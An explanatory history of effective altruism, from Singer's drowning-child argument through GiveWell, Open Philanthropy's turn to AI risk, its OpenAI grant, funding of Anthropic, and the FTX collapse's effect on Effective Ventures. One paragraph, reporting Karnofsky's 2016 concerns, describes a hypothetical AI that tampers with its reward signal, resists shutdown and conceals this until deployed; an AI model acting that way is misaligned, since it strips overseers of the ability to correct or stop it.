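# Effective altruism and AI safety: how a charity movement came to put AI risk first, and what its members and critics dispute

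## What effective altruism is and what it means by AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose supporters use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It developed around the University of Oxford between 2009 and 2012, at first among people who wanted to give to the world's poorest. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, puts its following at tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned to get hens out of cages and pressed governments to prepare for pandemics. A growing share of their effort now goes to reducing the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a vast scale, and EA donors were early funders of research on preventing it.

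The ideas behind effective altruism are older than its name. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) writes that seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name on 3 December 2011. They did not adopt an official definition. MacAskill defines effective altruism as working out how to do as much good as possible with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. He takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally, but calls this a working assumption that effective altruists could revise.

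### Singer's drowning child

By 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) used the emergency to ask what people in rich countries owe to strangers. He started from the premises that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death.

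Few people dispute that a passer-by should rescue a child drowning in a pond, but Singer argued that the principle behind this duty reaches much further. Distance doesn't matter, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child. Nor does the number of people who could help, so the rescuer's duty is no smaller when others are standing round the pond doing nothing. A donor might reply that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough, so nobody owes more than £5. Singer answered that this would follow only if everyone else did give £5, and they do not.

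Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty and that people do wrong when they buy clothes to look well dressed instead. The strong version of his principle would require people to give until giving more would cause them about as much suffering as it relieved. He also offered a milder version, which would require them to give up only things that have no moral significance, and he thought even that would transform society.

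One could deny the second premise and hold that our only duty is to do no harm. *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a study guide to the essay, argues that the pond case counts against this view, since a passer-by who lets the child drown has harmed nobody and still seems to have acted wrongly. There is still the question of how closely a distant famine resembles the pond. Singer granted that people can often judge the needs of those nearby better, but thought that trained relief workers had largely closed the gap, and his case depends on that being true. A donor to a foreign charity usually cannot see whether the help worked, as the rescuer at the pond can.

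### From giving more to giving where it does most good

EA's founders took up Singer's conclusion and also asked what results charities achieved. Charity ratings in the 2000s tended to look at overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman recalled in an Agence France-Presse explainer that Hong Kong's The Standard ran in 2026. Two finance professionals started GiveWell in 2007 to find out how much good a charity's work did.

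Some charitable programmes do far more good per dollar than others. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Toby Ord (2013) considered how to spend $40,000 on fighting blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or it could pay for more than 2,000 people in Africa to have surgery reversing the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, at under $20 each. Ord also reported that the least effective HIV/AIDS programme produced less than 0.1 percent of the value of the best. He argued that donors who ignore such differences let people die whom the same money could have saved.

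A rough later estimate put the cost at about $1,000 for each case of severe visual impairment, not $20, which would cut the ratio to forty to one. *Revisiting guide dogs and blindness prevention*, a post on the movement's online forum, notes that EAs have mostly dropped the comparison. One replacement compares the more than $1 million that rich governments will pay to save a citizen's life with the cost of saving a life where it is cheapest to do so. The 2025 edition of GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts that cost at between $3,500 and $5,500, depending on the charity. These are averages from models, but the gap is so wide that most of it would remain even if they were far off.

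EA also differed from Singer on the question of duty. MacAskill's definition concerns only how to make the most of whatever a person gives, and leaves open how much anyone must give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 percent wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition of EA. Ordinary members were more divided. Of 1,843 people who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5 percent thought of EA as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 percent as an opportunity.

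### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists use a three-part test to compare problems as different as blindness, factory farming and nuclear war. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, devised the test, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours refined it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three parts. Scale is how much solving the whole problem would improve the world. Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour already goes to the problem, which matters because the best opportunities go first and later money achieves less. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Multiplying scale by tractability and dividing by current spending gives the good that an extra dollar does.

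Take two imaginary charities, each fighting a different disease.

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the disease each year | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Current yearly spending against it | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Share of deaths that doubling the spending would prevent | 10% | 5% |
| Deaths that doubling would prevent | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per death prevented | $20,000 | $4,000 |

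Charity A fights a disease that kills five times as many people as the one Charity B fights, and that responds better to funding. A donor with $100,000 would still prevent 25 deaths by giving to Charity B and only five by giving to Charity A, because so little has been spent on the disease Charity B fights.

Lead poisoning is a real example of this kind. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed around 1 million deaths a year to it, similar to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis, while philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of the funding for either disease. It also looked tractable, since blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 percent after Bangladesh's food safety authority acted on lead in turmeric. Coefficient Giving and its partners raised more than $125 million based on this reasoning.

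The test has weaknesses, several of which 80,000 Hours lists itself. An advocate can raise a problem's score by defining it narrowly ("malaria" will beat "global health"). Neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons. The hardest step is comparing different kinds of benefits on one scale. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, a 0.1 percent cut in the risk of human extinction earns the same score as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, roughly what a cure for cancer would save. Anyone who accepts that equivalence will find it hard to rank bed nets above work to prevent extinction. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend heavily on people's values.

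### Cause areas, longtermism and AI safety

EAs call a broad problem of this sort a cause area, and they call comparing these areas cause prioritisation. Richard Chappell, a philosopher and EA proponent, told Agence France-Presse that the three big cause areas today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the last of these the most controversial.

People can serve any of the movement's causes through their jobs or donations. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to give away much of the pay. Its best-known practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur sentenced in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud. Amy Schiller, a critic of modern philanthropy, objects that the practice can support businesses that cause the harm charities then have to repair, according to *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings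 his giving movement to new donors* (2026), an Associated Press article published by La Nación. A less demanding option is the 10 percent pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to whichever organisations can use it best. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, counts 11,207 lifetime members.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now. Its adherents build on Singer's argument that a stranger's location does not affect how much she matters morally. They say the same of her date of birth, and add that the people still to be born may vastly outnumber those alive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Longtermists think such risks matter more than almost anything else because they threaten everyone who might ever live.

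AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including loss of human control over them. Much of it prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers working on the "alignment problem" try to keep such systems serving human values as they match and then surpass human abilities. *Effective altruism in depth* describes a worst case in which humans would have as little say over their future as chimpanzees now have over theirs. A tiny elite might also use AI to seize extreme power. The term as used here mostly doesn't cover faults of present-day systems, such as biased hiring software.

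*Effective altruism in depth* applies the three-part test to AI safety. It argues that the stakes are historic and that only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI stronger. It gives the least support for tractability. Nobody can run a trial of averted catastrophes, and Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative judgement when the goal is to make a rare disaster less likely. The arguments for bed nets and AI safety therefore share a method but rest on very different evidence.

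Longtermism is also no longer the only reason to worry about AI. In his opinion piece *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), Singer complains that some EAs have paid too much attention to extinction, but he regards controlling AI as a problem for people alive today.

### The main organisations and the rationalists

Five organisations come up constantly in any account of the movement:

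- GiveWell researches health and poverty charities and recommends those that save or improve the most lives per dollar.
- Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and Ord launched in 2009, recruits people to the 10 percent pledge.
- 80,000 Hours gives advice on careers that do good, and takes its name from the hours in a working life.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports its local groups.
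- Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed over $8 billion in grants since 2014, most of it from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The movement's organizations have overlapping origins. For example, Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell.

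The rationalist community, which overlaps with EA, formed online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rationalists try to reason better, especially about probabilities, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The two groups share many members and a belief that preventing extinction should be a high priority. Scott Alexander, who wrote Astral Codex Ten's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About "The Altruists"* (2026), belongs to both. He runs one of the best-known rationalist blogs, has taken the 10 percent pledge and calls EA "our movement". The overlap is only partial, since people can care about malaria without having read Yudkowsky, or fear AI without giving to charity.

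### Who counts as an effective altruist

EA has no membership roll and no leader. CEA describes its task as "stewarding the movement", but nobody has to join CEA to take part. When a memo circulating in the White House in 2026 cast Singer as the movement's philosophical figurehead, he replied that it exaggerated his importance and pointed to Ord and MacAskill. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies EA's principles to find better ways of helping others as taking part, however little they give. Estimates of the movement's size depend on who is counted. The pledge has about 11,000 signatories, while Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, writes of tens of thousands who give to the charities that evaluators recommend. Community surveys include only people who choose to answer, and MacAskill treats their results as merely suggestive.

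Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denies any link with EA, but eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's founders. These close ties do not establish what Amodei believes.

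The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), a hostile account in a conservative student newspaper, uses a much broader definition of who counts as an effective altruist. It links people to EA through old forum accounts, a 2016 conference talk, past employers and shared funders. These links show contact with the movement but are weak evidence of conviction, since anyone can open a forum account and organisations take grants from donors whose philosophy they do not share. The definition affects every later estimate. The movement seems to run much of AI safety if a past grant makes someone an EA, but its part looks far smaller if only people who claim the label count.

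### Four views of how EA and AI safety should relate

Some EAs want the movement to concentrate on AI because they think no other problem is as large or urgent. MacAskill has shifted his own work toward AI and now studies how to prepare for AGI. Others want the movement to keep several causes, including global health and animal welfare alongside AI. Singer told the Associated Press that AI safety is "one element" of EA and, in his view, not the majority one.

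A third camp would separate AI safety from EA, making it a field with its own institutions, open to people with no interest in EA's ethics. A fourth camp, with supporters on both the right and the left, wants society to limit EA's influence on AI. On the right, the Pentagon has posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Stanford Review alleges a coordinated campaign to slow AI down. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that money meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

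## How AI risk rose to the top of effective altruism, 2005 to 2022

People at Oxford were worrying about AI before effective altruism existed. In 2003, *Astronomical Waste*, an essay by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that the future could hold so many lives that anyone who wants to do the most good should concentrate on reducing existential risk. Bostrom founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Giving What We Can began in the same city in 2009, so people thinking hard about where to give had his institute close by.

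In the United States, Yudkowsky came to AI risk by thinking about the technology. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a very powerful AI would not share human values by default, and that someone had to work out how to give it those values before it was built. The rationalists gathered on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong. Charity rarely came up on LessWrong until 2010, when one article argued for giving generously and effectively and the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

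### GiveWell turns the idea down

Karnofsky heard these arguments in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In 2016 he described his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Two people from the rationalist circle, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, had pointed him to Bostrom's argument and told him AI was an especially important risk. He found the topic fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI need not have human values. But no one with relevant expertise seemed to endorse MIRI's claims, and he assumed the experts had good reasons. He also thought MIRI's staff overrated themselves, since they seemed to think they might build AGI on their own, well ahead of everyone else.

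GiveWell (2010) told readers in June of that year that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who would later help decide where much of the movement's money went, commented that he had many questions about existential risks.

Readers kept asking about MIRI, and in 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. His main argument was that MIRI had assumed advanced AI would be an agent, which works out the best action and then carries it out. He thought it could instead be a much safer tool, like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He also put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if MIRI ever switched on an AI that it had certified as friendly.

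### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He learned that most of their colleagues had no considered reply to MIRI, because they hadn't thought about the question or didn't want to look unserious by raising it. In January 2014 his team began a short investigation of AI risk.

Later that year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines greatly surpassed human intelligence. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he did not see any AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn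 between tools and agents.

In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute brought together AI academics, industry researchers and people who studied long-term risks in Puerto Rico. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called this meeting the turning point. An open letter followed, and Elon Musk donated $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The letter was broad, and Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's book, but it convinced him that experts were not holding back a strong counterargument.

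The case for worrying about AI had hardly changed between 2007 and 2015, but Karnofsky had changed his view of the people who rejected it. He now thought that no academic field had real expertise on the question, so he could infer little from experts' silence. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, a technique that trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and came to think that it might make agents easier to build than tools.

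All this comes from his own recollection, written after he had committed his organisation to the cause. His writing from June 2014 supports part of it. He said then that he was trying to find out whether the lack of work on AI risk reflected "justified confidence", and that he guessed it did not.

### The 2015 conference at Google

EA Global met at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, knew the movement mainly through people who were earning to give to global health charities. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled his surprise at the conference's focus on AI. Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed an AI takeover on the main panel, and most of the attendees he met wanted to talk about AI risk.

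In his 2015 Vox report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, Matthews complained that computer scientists had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. They argued that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would save more lives than any work on poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews answered that this logic could defend just about anything, and Ball's *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints his answer.

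Karnofsky had once made nearly the same objection to this kind of argument, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging" because someone who accepts it would hand over his wallet to a stranger who promised a large enough reward, however unlikely. But he had since found that the key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely argued this way. They generally expected to show that the scenarios they feared had a chance of at least 1 percent, or at least 10 percent. The people Matthews quoted were making a weaker argument than this one, which was winning over the movement's largest funder.

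Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that the people focused on AI were "in the minority", that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible, and that EA had always meant following the evidence to unexpected places. They also pointed out that Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year on Google's behalf towards education, development and renewable energy, gave the featured presentation just before the AI panel.

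Matthews now says he was wrong. At the conference he had met Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of its AI model, Claude. He also met Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he has an interest in the matter, and he is more likely to remember the attendees who became important. His account is still good evidence that future leaders of AI safety were at EA events before much EA money had gone into the field.

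### Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority

In 2011, GiveWell set up a branch to look for opportunities beyond proven charities, which became Open Philanthropy. In a March 2015 update on global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity as its top priority and put AI in the next group, along with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It considered AI highly important but couldn't tell how much more funding the field needed after Musk's donation.

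Open Philanthropy found a funding gap that summer at the Future of Life Institute, which had received nearly 300 applications for research grants and had about $6 million of Musk's money to spend. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 let the institute fund every proposal the review panel had judged strongest. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round. The 37 winning projects included one at MIRI and others led by Russell and by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, work on this grant persuaded staff that AI might justify a full-time hire, and they took on Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, for a trial.

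In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He argued that a philanthropist should treat this as urgent because building a field of research can take decades.

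Karnofsky worried about two kinds of catastrophe. Someone might misuse AI, or an AI system might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal could tamper with the signal and resist being switched off, and might do neither until it was capable enough and in use. Karnofsky did not think such an accident very likely. His case rested on the high stakes, the small number of people working on the problem and the technical questions that researchers could already study.

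His biggest reservation had long been whether the problem was tractable. He thought early research might prove useless, but that funding it would still bring capable people into the field. The commitment was mostly senior staff time, since he saw few projects ready for large grants.

Before going ahead, the team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent researchers who he thought might be sceptics had declined, so the sample probably favoured his view. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders had only his summary. He listed an "echo chamber" among the risks, because his closest advisers and the EA community might be reinforcing his views.

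### What EAs debated and what funders decided

By 2016 EAs had been arguing about AI for years on blogs, in comment threads and at conferences, where anyone could join in, but very few people decided what Open Philanthropy would fund. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give key individuals major weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his own shift from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in its decision to take on both AI risk and grants to EA organisations.

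Grants to EA organisations matter as much to this history as grants to AI researchers. Karnofsky had come to see effective altruists as the funder's natural "peer group", and he now wanted to pay for the community's growth. Beckstead led that work. He was also Karnofsky's housemate, and Karnofsky had learned about some other people's views through him. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his conversion, though that is hard for anyone to judge about himself.

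### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. Musk and Sam Altman were among its founders. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with another director for overseeing its safety and governance work.

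Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the funder expected most of the benefit of its $30 million grant to come from the partnership with OpenAI, not from the research the money would fund. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied risks. A role inside OpenAI would help the funder encourage safety research there and respond to events. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

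It also disclosed Karnofsky's ties to Amodei, who by then was a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano, who shared a house with them, was also a researcher there. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict of interest but did not remove it, since both men were technical advisers on AI to Open Philanthropy while working for the company it was funding.

The size of the $30 million grant to OpenAI puzzled people at the time. MIRI had warned about AI since the 2000s, but in October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the grant to OpenAI, which was building AI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017). In the discussion under Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), one commenter suggested that the funder wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organisation could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that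 this contradicted the stated reason for the grant, which was influence.

Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), a reprinted Economist editorial, asserts that effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic and have probably accelerated AI by creating more competing companies. The timing is evidence against EA money having played a large role in OpenAI's creation, since it arrived fifteen months after the company was founded, when it already had other substantial funding. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not because he needed the cash, and called it a misunderstanding to think that the grant had created OpenAI.

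The influence of ideas is harder to rule out, since Musk had shared a stage with Bostrom four months before OpenAI's launch. The same participant said that Karnofsky, as a board member, pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that outsiders could hardly tell how much difference this made.

### Anthropic

Effective altruism's connection with Anthropic is much closer. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to build a company that put safety first from the start. They launched it in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major donor to MIRI, led the first funding round of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, most of which came from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Donors linked to effective altruism had provided much of Anthropic's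 early capital, as investments rather than donations.

People linked to EA also helped govern Anthropic. Vox reported in 2023 that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, represented the first-round investors on the board. Muehlhauser had been running MIRI when Karnofsky published his 2012 critique, and had reviewed a draft. At the time of the Vox report, Anthropic was setting up a trust that would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The five initial trustees included a former managing director of GiveWell, the interim head of Effective Ventures (the legal parent of several EA organisations), and Christiano.

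Anthropic's founders defended building powerful AI by arguing that safety researchers need the most advanced models to experiment on. Whether the company sped up the AI race depends on how fast others would have moved without it, which no one can observe. The EA donors who backed it were betting that a safety-minded company at the front of the field would do more good than harm, but the movement as a whole never decided to make that bet.

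### Did the arguments persuade people, or did the money lead?

One explanation for AI's rise is that effective altruists heard the arguments and found them convincing. A more cynical one is that they were drawn by the funding. The order of events supports the first explanation up to about 2015. By then Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making their case for about a decade, and GiveWell had publicly turned MIRI down. When AI dominated conversations at the conference on Google's campus in August 2015, Open Philanthropy's only large commitment to the subject was the $1.2 million it had settled weeks before. A grant that small and recent cannot explain the attendees' interest in AI. Tallinn had been supporting MIRI for years, but there was too little private money to offer many attendees a career.

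After 2016, the timing is less helpful for separating the influence of arguments from that of money, because the same funder was paying for AI safety research and for the growth of the EA community. Someone who joined the movement in 2018 encountered strong arguments for working on AI safety and well-funded jobs in the field at the same time. 80,000 Hours, for example, was known in its early years for recommending earning to give, often to global health charities. By 2017 its ranked list of global problems put risks from AI at the top, above health in poor countries. It cited the scale of a possible catastrophe and the small number of people working to prevent one. Its advisers may well have reached that view on the merits, but the movement's largest funder had already made the same choice, and the dates alone cannot show whether one led to the other.

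Arguments seem to have persuaded the early believers, and events later persuaded some of the doubters. Karnofsky had known the main argument for about seven years before he accepted it, because of how AI researchers responded and how the technology had progressed. Matthews heard it from its best-known advocates in 2015 and rejected it, then accepted it after AI systems had improved enormously. Money turned a belief held by part of the movement into a profession that people could join.

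### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill was also involved. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. AI came first on its list of interests. By then 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem for about five years, so FTX's money cannot explain the cause's rise, though it greatly increased the funding available.

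By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million across all its areas, partly by giving more than a hundred "regrantors" budgets to make their own grants. They could back a project on their own judgement, with little of the published reasoning that had accompanied Open Philanthropy's large grants. The fund's AI grants included $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, and $6.5 million for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco.

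In September the fund offered the public prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15 percent, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070.

The Future Fund never judged the entries. Early in November, reports about the finances of Bankman-Fried's companies set off a rush of withdrawals from FTX, which could not pay its customers. Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

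## The Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures

When FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures (EV), the legal parent of CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and eight other projects. The collapse therefore became a legal problem for all of them, whether or not they had taken Bankman-Fried's money.

Effective Ventures (EV) began in 2011 as an umbrella organisation for the newly founded 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. For years, both the umbrella and a team inside it that looked after the community were called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The umbrella later became Effective Ventures, and CEA now refers only to the team, which Zachary Robinson runs.

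### One legal parent for eleven projects

EV was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lets projects operate under its legal status. One of these projects, 80,000 Hours, had its own leaders and chose its own work, but legally its employees worked for EV and its money belonged to EV. Founders could start a project without first setting up a charity, and the projects shared accountants and other support staff.

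Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British (EV UK) and one American (EV US). With both, a project could hire staff and offer donors tax relief in either country. Each had its own board of volunteer trustees. Until the crisis neither had a chief executive, so these part-time trustees also made the executive decisions.

Robinson became chief executive of EV US in January 2023 and later wrote about the strain in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). The trustees gave EV more time than most charity trustees give, but they had to divide it among so many projects that each got too little oversight. Nobody had settled what should happen if one project ran out of money or took a risk that endangered the others.

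EV had also grown fast. EV UK's income rose from £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the next year, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation*. It had 29 employees in mid-2021 and 102 two years later, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Yet in mid-2022 EV had only one in-house lawyer, who had started that July and covered only the British side.

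In 2022 some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Because EV held the money for all its projects, these projects were in effect spending general funds that nobody had allotted to them. Robinson calls this a clear mistake. EV had counted on millions more from FTX over the coming years, and when FTX collapsed, EV faced a financial crisis as well as possible claims on the money it had already received.

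### The inquiry and the settlement

EV UK reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. It held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. The trustees set this money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who report their suspicions before handling property that may come from crime. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month after EV UK's report.

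The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted quickly in the crisis to protect the charity's money, and found no evidence that anyone had acted against the charity's interests. It was more critical of how EV had operated beforehand. EV had not trained its trustees to recognise conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require new ones to declare any. Because Beckstead and MacAskill also held roles in FTX's philanthropy, it was not always clear whether they were acting for EV or for its donor. EV had financial rules but did not consistently follow them. The inquiry covered the charity's assets and governance, so it did not settle whether EA's leaders should have distrusted Bankman-Fried.

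In December 2023 both charities settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate. They paid $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. EV UK's share was about $4.2 million, which leaves roughly $22.5 million for EV US. All of the money came either from FTX or from donors who agreed to this use of it, so people who later gave to the projects were not paying for the settlement.

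EV also commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV did not publish the details, because it had promised some people confidentiality and wanted to keep its legal privilege. Outsiders therefore have to trust a summary from the organisation under investigation. The finding also leaves open whether anyone at EV missed or excused warning signs.

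### What the projects' shared reputation cost them

For the first weeks after FTX collapsed, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about it. EV's lawyers had warned that the estate could use careless remarks in court. A successful claim would have hurt every project, so a group that wanted a public reckoning would have risked the money of groups that did not care about one. MacAskill tried several times to publish his thoughts, but the lawyers strongly advised against it.

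Under the policy, EAs, who pride themselves on open argument, heard least from the best-informed people. Robinson believes the policy seriously damaged the community's ability to understand what had happened and contributed to a loss of trust in prominent EAs. He is unsure whether it was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits.

Everyone who sat on either board when FTX collapsed has since left. Some had to stay out of all matters involving FTX and could contribute little, some were exhausted, and some disagreed with the rest of the board or with EA's leaders. One resigned over sexual misconduct, which an outside law firm investigated. In choosing replacements, the boards gave less weight to philosophy and familiarity with EA and more to experience running organisations.

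Robinson concluded more broadly that EA organisations undervalue experience compared with intelligence and shared values. A commenter who had also wanted EV to hire more outside experts reviewed the major problems he knew of there and found that such experts had done worse than EAs about as often as they had done better. A second commenter had tried the same exercise and also got mixed results. These tallies are informal, and some experts may have arrived too late to fix a problem that insiders had created. The regulator's criticisms of EV's finances and conflict-of-interest procedures still give Robinson's view some support, since other charities have long had standard ways of handling both.

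### The break-up

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Separation would give each its own board and prevent a lawsuit or scandal at one from threatening the rest. The projects also wanted different things from EV. Some depended on speaking publicly about EA, while others did not use the label and preferred to avoid publicity.

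The dates below come from Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) and from the projects' announcements.

| Project | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Independent since 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group | Independent since 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI | Independent since 28 February 2025 |
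| 80,000 Hours | Left on 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, an online fellowship for teenagers | Independent since 11 April 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker | Independent by 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the magazine Asterisk | Had left by early 2026 |
| EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants | Part of CEA since 1 July 2025 |
| Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford | Closed by mid-2024, sold in November 2025 |
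| CEA | Still inside EV in early 2026, and planning to leave by the middle of the year |

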